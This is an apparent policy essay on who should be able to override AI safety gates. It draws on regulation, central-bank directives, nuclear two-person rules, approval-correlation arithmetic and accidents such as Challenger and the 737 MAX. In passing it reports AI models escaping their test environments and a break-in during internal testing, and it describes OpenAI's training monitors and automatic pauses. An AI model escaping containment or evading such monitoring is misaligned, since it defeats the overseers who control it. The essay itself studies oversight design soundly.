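| Source of power | Can it block a release? | Can it stop a model already in use? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | No | Yes, backed by fines |
| California SB 53 | No, but breaking a published framework can bring a fine | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | No | No |
| US export controls | Possibly, on untested legal grounds | Commerce did so in June 2026, on the same grounds |
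| White House request | Only if the company agrees, as OpenAI did | Only if the company agrees |

### Approval before release or recall afterwards

The MONITOR Act would regulate AI models somewhat like medicines. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. The FDA aims to finish a standard review in about ten months and a priority review in about six, after trials that usually take years. A leading AI model is out of date within that time, so a regulator would have to decide in weeks, with much less evidence.

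Approval requires a company to prove its case before it can release a product, whereas a recall usually requires the authority to find the problem while people are already using the product. But approved products may still need to be recalled. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues later estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The harm appeared only when very large numbers of people took the drug for a long time, and some dangers of an AI model may likewise appear only once millions of people use it.

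Regulators who approve products also have personal stakes, which push them toward caution. The public blames them for a disaster they allowed and hardly notices a useful product that arrives late. Take the earlier made-up numbers, in which releasing a dangerous model costs society 100 and blocking a safe one costs 5. Suppose the regulator feels the full 100 but only 1 of the 5. It will approve a model only when

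100p < 1(1−p),

or when the chance of danger, p, is below about 1%. Society's limit was 4.8%, so the regulator will needlessly block every model in between.

The executive in the earlier example made the opposite mistake by releasing models with up to a 20% chance of danger. With these numbers, that mistake is worse. Releasing a model with a 20% chance of danger leaves society about 16 units worse off, on average, than blocking it would, while blocking one with a 1% chance leaves society about 4 units worse off than releasing it would.

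A regulator should accept more risk when people badly need the product. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculated how much risk of approving a useless drug a regulator should accept. The usual standard is 2.5%, but the paper put the best figure for pancreatic cancer at around 25%, because the disease kills most patients quickly and they lose little by trying a drug that fails. The case is similar when defenders need a blocked model against an attack already under way, and a regulator with one fixed standard would get it wrong.

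A recall can work quickly for hosted AI models, as when Anthropic switched off two of them within hours of the Commerce letter. Published weights can't be recalled, so a regulator can control them only by requiring approval before release. Neither approach would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test in the same month that Commerce cleared GPT-5.6 for wide release. A regulator that looks only at releases doesn't oversee the safety gates before training and staff use.

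### Speed, expertise and capture

Government intervention was fast in June 2026, though critics usually expect it to be slow. Commerce gave Anthropic an hour and a half, and both interventions ended within three weeks, less than the six weeks Anthropic later chose to delay its own training. But officials moved quickly because they skipped most of the steps that make a decision fair, such as published criteria and a hearing. A regulator that had to follow those steps would take longer, as the Commission's ten working days suggest. Lawmakers could allow an immediate stop and require a hearing soon afterwards, as the nuclear rules do for operators who break a license condition in an emergency.

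Lack of expertise is a more serious difficulty. OpenAI had to send its own specialists to explain GPT-5.6 to the officials testing it, which put those officials in much the same position as a board that learns about a model from management. If officials approve any model they can't find fault with, their formal power adds little. Governments can hire outside experts, as the AI Act allows, but good evaluators are scarce and developers pay them more. In an essay that Rozenshtein quotes, Amodei proposes that the government block models "in light of third-party assessment", so that officials would not have to do all the technical work.

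The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Companies can easily influence an agency that depends on them for its knowledge. Before the 737 MAX crashes, American regulators had left much of aircraft certification to Boeing. A company could also use a regulator against its competitors. Amazon was reportedly the trusted partner that reported the flaw in Fable. It invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, but it also sells its own models. Nothing public shows that Amazon acted to gain an advantage. Still, a rival's tip could lead a regulator to take a product off the market before its maker can respond, so the regulator should at least reproduce the finding first.

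### When the government wants fewer safeguards

In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on AI than Anthropic did, although the argument so far has assumed that officials want more safety than companies do. The Associated Press reported on February 24 that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to open the company's technology to unrestricted military use or lose its government contract. Amodei objected to the technology's use in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. Defense officials warned that they could also label the company a supply chain risk, or invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to use its products without its consent.

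Anthropic refused. According to the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon applied the label, which it had never given to an American company. The label was still in force in mid-June, while Anthropic fought it in court, according to Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026).

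The dispute concerned how one customer could use a model, and no failed gate was involved. But a government with the power to license models could have backed the same demand with a much stronger threat. That worry became more concrete in June, when Commerce took Anthropic's models offline because it thought their safeguards were too weak, four months after the Pentagon had punished the company for keeping restrictions in place. The administration reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. Outsiders can't tell how much of the decision was about security.

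If a model needs both the company's approval and the government's, an official can delay a safe model but can't release one that the company thinks is dangerous. This is a strong reason to give officials the power to stop a model but not to force its release. Officials could still offer to approve one model in return for weaker limits on another, but that bargain would be harder to strike if they had to explain their decisions in public.

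### How governments direct central banks

Canada and Britain have long had a similar problem with their central banks. Interest rates affect everyone, so elected politicians want some control over them, but politicians are tempted to set rates too low before an election. Both countries leave the decision to the central bank, which the government can overrule only publicly.

The Canadian government's power to direct its central bank grew out of a dispute with the bank's governor, James Coyne. Around 1960 Coyne kept money tighter than ministers wanted, while they denied responsibility for his policy. In 1961 the government tried to remove him with a bill declaring his post vacant. The Senate rejected it, but Coyne resigned anyway. His successor, Louis Rasminsky, took the job on the understanding that the bank would ordinarily run monetary policy, but that a government that disapproved of the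 policy had the right and the responsibility to direct the bank.

Parliament put this understanding into law in 1967. Under section 14 of the Bank of Canada Act, the finance minister and the governor must consult regularly. If they still disagree after a further consultation, the minister may, with the cabinet's approval, give the governor a written directive. The directive must be "in specific terms" and apply for a specified period, and the bank must obey it. The government must publish it immediately in the *Canada Gazette*, the official record, and lay it before Parliament within 15 days or, if Parliament is not sitting, soon after it next sits. No finance minister has issued a directive.

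Britain's version is narrower. Under section 19 of the Bank of England Act 1998, the Treasury can direct the bank on monetary policy only after consulting its governor, and only if the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it. The Treasury must make a formal order and lay it before Parliament. The order lapses after 28 days, not counting long recesses, unless both Houses approve it, and after three months even if they do. No government has used this power either, even in the financial crisis of 2008 or the pandemic.

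Governments probably leave these powers unused for several reasons. A minister who signs specific instructions becomes responsible for the result and can no longer blame the bank, as Canadian ministers did when Coyne was governor. Rasminsky also made clear that a governor who could not in good conscience carry out a directive should resign, and a resignation over a public quarrel would frighten the government's lenders.

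Governments and central banks also have limited room to disagree. The British Treasury sets the inflation target, and the Canadian government agrees on one with its central bank, so disputes are mostly about how to reach a goal that the government has already accepted. For AI, elected officials would publicly set the acceptable level of risk, and an independent body would judge whether a particular model met it.

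An override power may also go unused because the central banker gives way before the government invokes it, as in Lohmann's model. The record in Canada and Britain is as consistent with that explanation as with real independence. But American experience suggests that leaving out the formal power does not stop politicians from applying pressure. The US president has no legal authority to direct the Federal Reserve, yet Richard Nixon pressed its chairman, Arthur Burns, for easier money before the 1972 election, as the economist Burton Abrams documented in 2006 from Nixon's tape recordings. A Canadian governor under the same pressure could at least ask the minister to put the demand in writing.

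American officials acted less openly in June 2026. The order to Anthropic was a letter that stayed secret until Bloomberg published it four days later, according to the Harvard Law Review. The public first learned of the request to OpenAI from a report about an internal memo. Under a rule like Canada's, officials could still have acted within hours, but they would have had to publish the order, name the models, give their reasons and set an end date.

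The same form of directive would suit the rare case in which a minister wants to release a model that an independent regulator has blocked, for instance to repair hospital software during an attack. The directive would name the model, the test it had failed and the organizations allowed to use it, and would lapse within weeks unless the legislature approved it. If the model had failed a test for weapons risks, officials could not publish every detail, so a committee of legislators would have to see the full directive in private.

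Publicity would restrain such a minister less than it restrains a finance minister, because bond traders react to a bad monetary decision within minutes, while a reckless AI release might do no visible harm for months. A central bank can also raise rates again after a directive lapses, but nobody can recall published model weights, so a minister should never be able to order their release.

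## The case for requiring several people to agree

A minister, a chief executive or an engineer who can override a gate alone may misuse that power or misjudge a model. A company could instead require at least two people to approve before a blocked model goes ahead. The United States has long used a similar but limited safeguard for its nuclear weapons.

### Two people at every weapon

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* requires at least two qualified people to be present whenever anyone has authorized access to an American nuclear weapon. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept for Nuclear Explosive Operations* calls for two people who each have technical knowledge of the task and are in a position to detect a wrong or unauthorized step.

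Both people must first pass a security investigation, a medical screening, a check of their personnel files and qualifications, and an interview. Officials reassess them periodically and remove anyone who no longer meets the standard.

The two-person rule is also built into the layout of missile silos. President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* describes launch keys set too far apart for one person to turn both in the short time allowed. It quotes the Air Force's aim that "a lone individual cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". The rule therefore guards against an operator who is rogue, tired or mistaken. Two people who conspire can still defeat it, which is one reason for the screening.

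### One person decides to launch

No such rule applies to the president, who can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent. Nobody holds a formal veto, as President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* explains. In *NC3 Decision Making*, the historian Wellerstein (2019) traces the written policy to 1948 and the practice to August 10, 1945, when Truman ordered no more atomic bombings without his explicit authority. The secretary of defense mainly advises, and a determined president could bypass a secretary who objected.

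Military officers might refuse an obviously insane order. But Wellerstein doubts that a bad order would be so easy to recognize, since it might come during a crisis, from a president whose advisers were urging escalation. The officers would also have no formal procedure for challenging it.

The Pentagon wants a weapon that always works when the president authorizes its use and never detonates otherwise. The two officers with keys prevent anyone from launching without the president's order and carry out that order when it comes, but it isn't their job to decide whether to start a nuclear war.

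Wellerstein gives the usual reasons for letting one person decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A president under attack may have only minutes, and an enemy may not believe a threat that depends on several people agreeing. Early in the Cold War, Americans also wanted a civilian to restrain generals who seemed readier to use the bomb. These reasons hardly apply to a blocked AI model, because its release can nearly always wait a few days and deters no enemy. Wellerstein also notes that civilian control doesn't require a single civilian, since two could hold the authority jointly.

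Two-person rules often require two people to carry out a decision but let one person make it. The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* extends the idea to any "crucial asset", and AI developers have applied it to model weights. In a non-binding plan from October 2024, Anthropic proposed to end standing high-privilege access to its weights. An employee who needed access would have to give a reason, get approval from another employee and confirm the request on a hardware device, and would then get only temporary access. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it listed two-party authorization for access to the weights among its controls.

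Two-person control of a model's weights makes it harder for one employee to steal the model, but it doesn't help if the chief executive approves a release that should never have happened. A company can truthfully advertise this control even if one person can override every safety gate alone.

### Fewer bad approvals and fewer good ones

Requiring a second approval for the decision itself changes which mistakes an organization makes. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz worked this out in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). They compared a hierarchy, where a project needs approval at every level, with what they called a polyarchy, where a project that one reviewer turns down can still go to another. If each of two independent reviewers approves a project with probability f, the hierarchy accepts it with probability f² and the polyarchy with probability

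1 − (1−f)².

Suppose each reviewer approves 80% of good projects and 20% of bad ones. The hierarchy then accepts 64% of the good projects and 4% of the bad, while the polyarchy accepts 96% of the good and 36% of the bad. A polyarchy suits a business where most ideas are sound and failures do little harm, while a hierarchy suits one where bad projects are common or ruinous.

A developer can accidentally create a polyarchy, in which any one person's approval is enough. If two executives can each waive a requirement, a product team refused by one will ask the other.

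### Adding a second approver

In the earlier example with a single override holder, the override did more harm than good. Three in ten blocked models were dangerous, and a dangerous release counted as a loss of 100 and a needless block as a loss of 5. The holder approved 20% of dangerous models (a = 0.2) and 80% of safe ones (b = 0.8). Now suppose each release needs a second approval, from someone equally skilled who judges independently.

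Both will approve a dangerous model with probability a² = 0.04 and a safe one with probability b² = 0.64. The average gain from freeing safe models is

0.7 × 0.64 × 5 = 2.24,

and the average loss from freeing dangerous ones is

0.3 × 0.04 × 100 = 1.2.

The second approver cuts the gain by a fifth, from 2.8, and the loss by four-fifths, from 6. The override is now worth having.

This depends heavily on the word "independently". Suppose that in a share ρ of cases the second approver simply does what the first one did, and makes a fresh judgment in the rest. (This ρ is also the statistical correlation between their decisions on dangerous models, and between their decisions on safe ones.) The chance that both approve a dangerous model is then

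ρa + (1−ρ)a² = 0.04 + 0.16ρ,

and the chance that both approve a safe one is 0.64 + 0.16ρ. The average gain becomes 2.24 + 0.56ρ and the average loss becomes 1.2 + 4.8ρ. They are equal when

1.04 = 4.24ρ,

or when ρ is about 0.25. Above that level, the override stops paying. Copying adds equally to both kinds of approval, but each extra dangerous release does far more harm than an extra safe one does good.

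| Who must approve | Chance a dangerous model gets through | Chance a safe model gets through | Average gain | Average loss | Does the override pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 20% | 80% | 2.8 | 6 | No |
| Two, independent | 4% | 64% | 2.24 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Two, with ρ = 0.5 | 12% | 72% | 2.52 | 3.6 | No |
| Two, independent but lenient under launch pressure (a = 0.5, b = 0.9) | 25% | 81% | 2.84 | 7.5 | No |
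| Three, independent | 0.8% | 51% | 1.79 | 0.24 | Yes |

With these numbers, three independent approvers do slightly better than two, but four do worse than three, because three already block nearly all the dangerous models and a fourth mostly stops safe ones. Adding approvers also does little to fix the problem of correlated decisions. If the other two approvers go along with the first in a share ρ of cases, the override does more harm than good once ρ passes about 0.33, which is only slightly higher than the threshold with two approvers.

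### Why approvers make the same mistakes

Weapon designers have the same problem with hardware. An American nuclear weapon typically contains two "stronglinks", switches that stay locked until they receive a particular signal. Designers give the two switches different signal patterns so a flaw that opens one is unlikely to open the other.

Making two executives independent of each other is harder. If both own shares in the company, a delay costs them both money. If both report to the chief executive, each knows what the boss hopes to hear. They may also rely on the same briefing. If the test team has missed a dangerous ability, everyone who reads its summary will miss it too, so requiring more signatures gives the public no extra protection.

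A launch date also influences everyone at once. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees alerted top executives months before OpenAI's models escaped their test environments. The executives replied that tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. A second executive working to the same schedule would have been a weak check on the first.

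Unanimity can be a bad sign. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites a rule from the Babylonian Talmud under which an accused person went free if every judge voted guilty, because a court in which nobody could find a defense had stopped looking for one. An AI company needn't go that far, but it could have its two approvers write down their verdicts before talking to each other, and occasionally test both on old cases whose answers it already knows. It would need the old cases because real overrides should be too rare to show how often the two make the same mistake.

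### Vetoes over OpenAI's training runs

OpenAI has proposed requiring several people to agree on the decision itself, at least during training. On September 28, 2026, it published guidelines on what a safety case for frontier training should contain. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese account by 卜, describes the procedure. In the safety case, the company has to explain how it is keeping the model from learning bad behavior, how well it has isolated the model and how it monitors the run. Another staff member then looks for flaws in the argument and estimates the risk separately in a dissent report, and the training team has to respond.

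The case then goes to several senior leaders, including a head of research or research vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Training continues only if none of them vetoes it, which makes this a hierarchy in Sah and Stiglitz's sense.

The dissent report addresses the problem of the shared briefing well, because it gives the reviewers a second account written by someone whose task was to find fault. It does less about the reviewers' shared employer. According to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), the research leaders in charge of a run are also responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI wants their performance reviews to reflect this. That gives them a reason to be careful, but a research leader who reviews a run from their own department also wants it to succeed, so their veto is probably a weaker check than the head of safety's.

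The guidelines also call for a run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. OpenAI's 30-minute rule from August relied on people to act. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the monitoring tools also had up to 30 minutes to send the alert, so a run could continue for an hour after the first sign of trouble, or longer if nobody was at their desk. The automatic pause limits the delay when nobody responds, but the company still needs the August rule for cases where someone acknowledges the alert and then hesitates.

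Two further provisions would make the vetoes more useful. Staff should have a plan ready for pausing every run that depends on a safety case if they discover something that could invalidate it, such as a new security flaw. Oversight bodies such as the board's Safety and Security Committee should also be able to see the safety cases, and auditors should have enough access to check them. In late September, OpenAI was still putting all of this into practice and expected to revise it.

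The second approver in Anthropic's controls on its model weights can stop a thief, while each of OpenAI's reviewers can stop a leader who has misjudged a training run. A developer needs both protections. However, OpenAI's vetoes apply only to training, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision on a release. Anthropic comes closer to a two-key rule for releases that depend on a marginal-risk argument, because the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve them.

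### Deadlock

People are less likely to reach agreement when more of them must agree. Wellerstein mentions sociological research going back to Georg Simmel in 1908, which a colleague of his summed up by saying that two people can get things done but "three or more gum up the works".

When approvers disagree about overriding a gate, the gate's decision stands and the model stays blocked. In the example, two approvers leave 36% of the safe models blocked, compared with 20% for one approver. This is a real drawback, but usually bearable. With the other numbers unchanged, a single approver becomes the better choice only if a needless block costs more than about 43, nearly half the cost of releasing a dangerous model.

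Waiting for a second approver could cause serious harm if hospitals were under attack and only the blocked model could repair their software. Wellerstein suggests that a system requiring several people to agree on using nuclear weapons could let one person decide in circumstances fixed beforehand, so that an enemy would gain nothing by killing one of them. An AI company should be wary of copying this, because a team in a hurry could wait until the stricter approver was on a plane and then ask only the other. It would be safer to name deputies in advance and always require two signatures.

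*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* suggests another way to limit deadlock. Four groups at the company would all have to sign off on a risky deployment, but people in them could disagree with a decision without every disagreement counting as a veto. Each group would also have a "big red button" to stop things immediately in an emergency, so that one hesitant colleague could not keep a dangerous model running.

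### Relying on the other signature

Each approver may also check less carefully because someone else will check too. Even a small decline in care can undo the benefit. If two independent approvers each still recognize 80% of the safe models but pass dangerous ones 28% of the time instead of 20%, the average loss rises to about 2.35 and the override is no longer worth having.

Committees weaken accountability when nobody can tell afterwards who approved what. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every consequential decision to have a named owner. They also want a record of who challenged the decision and what they said, made before anyone acts on it. The owner would be judged on how well the decision was made, so a reasonable choice that turned out badly would not ruin a career. The public would see a summary, but the names of junior staff who objected would stay confidential.

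When two people must approve, naming only one of them as the owner could weaken the check, because the other might feel like just a witness. It would be better for each to write and sign their own reasons, and to answer for the approval as if nobody else had signed.

### Choosing who holds the keys

The Department of Defense bars anyone with "Sigma 14" access from a two-person team that could gain access to a nuclear weapon, because Sigma 14 covers information about how someone might get around the controls that prevent unauthorized use. By the same reasoning, an engineer who knows the gaps in a company's monitoring shouldn't be one of the two people who can unlock the weights, though that engineer would be well suited to write a dissent report.

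A key-holder also has to be able to refuse without being replaced. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe their dismissal from its safety and alignment staff. Wang had co-led the safety cases program. They deny being the source of a leak to the press, and they write that the abrupt dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. The letter gives one side of a dispute, and its writers held no formal veto. But whoever was right, a reviewer who sees a colleague dismissed this way may hesitate to block a run. A company could reduce that fear by requiring the board's consent to remove a key-holder.

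### One key outside the company

The surest way to keep the approvers from all reporting to the same boss is to include one who doesn't work for the company. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an outside supervisor who can stop three kinds of action: starting a training run above a stated size, releasing a model above a stated capability, and letting autonomous agents operate outside their isolated environment. All participating developers would contribute to a fund that pays the supervisor, who would not report to the chief executive. As of October 2026, they knew of no frontier developer that had said who outside the company could stop anything. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they have a stake in the proposal.

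A key for overrides could be narrower, because the outsider would act only after a gate had blocked a model. In the earlier example, a model solves 23 hacking tasks when the limit is 20, two weeks before its launch. An executive who still wanted to release it would write a request naming the failed test, the proposed customers and an end date. The outsider would get the raw results and a dissent report directly from the people who wrote them, and would write a verdict before discussing the case with the company.

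If either signatory refused, or the outsider didn't answer within ten days, the model would stay blocked. The outsider could later withdraw consent and halt a hosted model without the other's agreement, but could never force a release. Retests, reinterpretations of the result and amendments to the rule would need the same two signatures.

An outsider knows less than a second executive, but the outsider's independence can matter more. Suppose the outsider is as good as an insider at spotting dangerous models but, when in doubt, turns down half of the safe ones. If the outsider and the executive judge independently, they free 40% of the safe models and 4% of the dangerous ones, for an average gain of 1.4 and a loss of 1.2. The override in this example does slightly more good than harm. It would do more harm than good if the outsider were replaced by a better-informed colleague whose judgment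 has a correlation of 0.5 with the executive's. However, an outsider who knew too little to recognize danger would be no use.

The outsider cannot be completely independent either, because they depend on the company for access and may have worked there before or hope to work there later. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend fixed terms, a cooling-off period before anyone moves between the two sides, and a public record of every limit the company places on access. They also recommend recording the supervisor's decisions not to act, because officials can hold a power for years without using it. Switzerland's financial regulator voiced concerns about Credit Suisse for years and took many smaller measures, but it never used its strongest one before the bank collapsed in 2023.

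A developer could set this up by contract without waiting for a law, but it could also leave the contract if a refusal became expensive enough. Rosenbacke and colleagues think investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers could discourage this by dealing only with developers that accept supervision, but they expect the most powerful systems to eventually need a law. Until then, a notice period of a year or more would at least prevent a company from leaving to release a model that the outsider had just refused.

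## What happened when safeguards were overridden, or could not be

In January 1986, Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, was a kind of outside key-holder for NASA because it could hold up a launch by advising against it. On the evening of January 27 it advised against launching Challenger, but by midnight it had reversed its advice. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff the next morning, and all seven people aboard died. Advocates of gates that nobody can override usually cite accidents like this, but people have also died because an automatic safeguard was wrong and nobody could override it in time.

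### Challenger

Each booster came in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between them against hot gas. On the coldest earlier flight, with the O-rings at 53°F, gas had leaked past a seal and left soot behind it. Forecasters expected about 26°F for Challenger's launch. According to the official inquiry, the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the O-rings were at least 53°F.

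Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center objected. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager, said the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that NASA might have to wait until April to meet it. The engineers' evidence was thin. Roger Boisjoly, who argued hardest for a delay, could not quantify the danger, and soot had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F.

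Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague kept arguing until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president then told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and four managers approved the launch without polling the engineers. In earlier reviews, Thiokol had always had to prove that the motor was ready to fly. Lund later testified that NASA's reaction had left them trying to prove that it would fail, which they couldn't do.

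Mulloy had already been waiving a safeguard for months. In July 1985, after an O-ring failed to seal on an earlier flight, he imposed a launch constraint, which was supposed to hold until NASA solved the problem or had good reason to think it would not recur. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row, and again for Challenger. The officials above him who approved the launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers, although NASA's procedures required Marshall to report constraints to them.

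The link between the waivers and the disaster is looser than cause and effect. The Rogers Commission found that the constraint applied to the joint at the booster's nozzle. The seal that failed on Challenger was in a joint between two segments, on which Marshall had put no constraint. NASA also had no launch rule on joint temperature, so Mulloy maintained that no waiver was needed the night before the launch. The Commission still judged that waiving constraints had apparently come at the expense of flight safety. It also concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed themselves, against their engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer".

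### Chernobyl

Three months later, on April 26, 1986, a reactor at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine exploded while operators were testing whether a turbine that was slowing down could still power the reactor's cooling pumps. Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that August that the operators had broken a series of rules and disabled several protections. International advisers largely accepted this account until new evidence led them to revise it in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7.

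The operators had disconnected the emergency cooling system, but the plant's rules allowed this with the chief engineer's permission, which he had given. They had also blocked an automatic shutdown that would have followed the loss of both turbines, which normal procedures required them to do at low power. A third protection, against low water in the steam drums, had two settings, and the lower one stayed active throughout.

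None of this seems to have made much difference. The advisory group believed that the missing emergency cooling did not affect the accident. It thought the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor slightly earlier if it had not been blocked. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, estimates that blocking it probably delayed the destruction by 39 seconds.

The shutdown system at Chernobyl was itself dangerous. When control rods entered the core from their highest position, they first pushed water out of its lower part, which briefly sped up the nuclear reaction there. Engineers at another Soviet plant had discovered this in 1983. The chief designer told other plants about it and promised changes, but never made them. Inserting the rods at Chernobyl was probably a decisive step in the explosion. The reaction also tended to speed up as more of the cooling water turned to steam,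 so a small disturbance could grow quickly.

The operators still made serious mistakes. They broke a rule by withdrawing too many control rods, and they ran the test at 200 megawatts after failing to reach the planned 700, changing the procedure as they went. But the computer that calculated the margin of control rods was about 50 meters from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to complete a cycle, and the operators did not know how important that margin was to safety. The advisory group therefore put more of the blame on the design and on a weak regulator that couldn't resist pressure for production, while calling some of the operators' actions "most ill judged".

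Two workers died that night and 28 more people died of acute radiation sickness within weeks, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, an industry account. Estimates of later cancer deaths vary widely. Soviet officials told the advisory group that they had since introduced a two-key system for bypassing the emergency protection and banned any bypass while a reactor was at power. They also altered the fuel and made the shutdown faster. The reactor's design had contributed more to the explosion than the bypasses had, so these design changes probably improved safety more than the two-key system did.

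### The Uber test car

On March 18, 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its own software was driving. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives Uber's and Volvo's reasons. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the car's brakes were not built to prioritize between conflicting commands.

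Uber's own software could brake, but its engineers worried that false alarms would cause violent stops. When the software detected an emergency, it held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the human operator time to take over. If, after that second, even the hardest braking it was allowed could not prevent a crash, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

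In Tempe the sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then went through its built-in one-second delay. The operator was looking down toward her phone, which was streaming a television show. Uber had cut the crew from two to one the previous autumn so that it could run more cars.

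Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its own braking system switched on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three, compared with 39 in the real crash. Volvo had an interest in that result, and the simulation assumed its sensors worked perfectly. Uber's later changes also suggest it could have kept the safeguard all along. Within nine months it had moved its radars to another frequency, worked out with Volvo which braking command should take priority, and turned Volvo's system back on. It also removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms, though it was now testing at no more than 25 miles per hour.

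The operator was the last safeguard left after other people had removed or weakened the rest. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor safety practices as a contributing one. It also faulted Arizona for too little oversight. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

### Safeguards that people could not override

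An aircraft's thrust reversers direct engine thrust forward to slow it on the runway, but they can destroy the aircraft if they open in flight. In 1991 a reverser opened on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 over Thailand, and all 223 people aboard died. Designers therefore have good reason to lock the reversers until the aircraft is on the ground, but the lock needs a way to detect the landing.

On the Airbus A320 in 1993, the thrust reversers stayed locked until at least 6,300 kilograms on each main landing gear had compressed its shock absorber. The spoilers, panels that rise from the wings to help slow the aircraft, needed either the same signal or fast-turning wheels on both sides. On September 14, Lufthansa flight 2904 came in to land at Warsaw in heavy rain. The crew had heard warnings of sudden wind changes and was flying about 20 knots above the recommended minimum speed, as the flight manual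 advised in such conditions.

The *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) describes a landing on a 2,800-meter runway. The aircraft's right wheels touched down 770 meters along the runway, and its left wheels nine seconds later, at 1,525 meters. In between, the pilot tried to brake, got no response and asked the other pilot for help. The reversers and spoilers worked only once the left wheels were down, and the wheel brakes about four seconds after that. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people aboard died, a pilot and a passenger.

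The investigators mostly blamed the crew's decisions during the approach, and a slower landing might have ended safely even with the lock. Still, the pilots knew they were on the runway and could not override the lock. Letting them release the reversers by hand would have helped in Warsaw but would also have brought back some of the danger the lock was there to prevent.

Pilots of Boeing's 737 MAX could in principle override MCAS, an automatic system that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing had let MCAS act on one sensor even though the aircraft carried two. On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor set it off on Lion Air flight 610 from Jakarta. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

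Two switches in the cockpit would have stopped MCAS. Another crew had used them on the same aircraft the day before, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, and had landed safely. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the crew of flight 610 never worked out what was happening. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 knew about the switches and used them on March 10, 2019, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the backup wheel by hand. Power to the system came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

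Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize the fault and respond within seconds. After the crashes, it changed the system to compare both sensors, activate only once per event and never push harder than pilots could counteract by pulling back on the controls. Having an override is of little use to people who don't know what they are overriding or don't have time to find out.

The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had a little more time. Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, he was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when the satellite warning system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm, because the system was new, ground radar showed nothing, and he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile exhaust.

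It isn't certain that Petrov prevented a war, because he could not launch anything himself and other people would have had to act on the warning before the Soviet Union retaliated. The story also rests largely on recollections from the 1990s, including his own. He later admitted that he had been far from sure. But he checked the alarm against evidence that did not come from the satellites, and if he had been wrong, Soviet radars would still have detected the attack within minutes.

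### Cases from AI companies

The AI record is much weaker because it consists mostly of leaks and company statements rather than official inquiries. In the earliest case, in 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without clearance from the board it had set up with OpenAI to review AI systems before release. The Indian news site Madhyamam Online, relaying an investigation by The New Yorker, reports that OpenAI had advised against the test. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, heard about the test informally after an OpenAI board meeting in which Sam Altman had not mentioned it.

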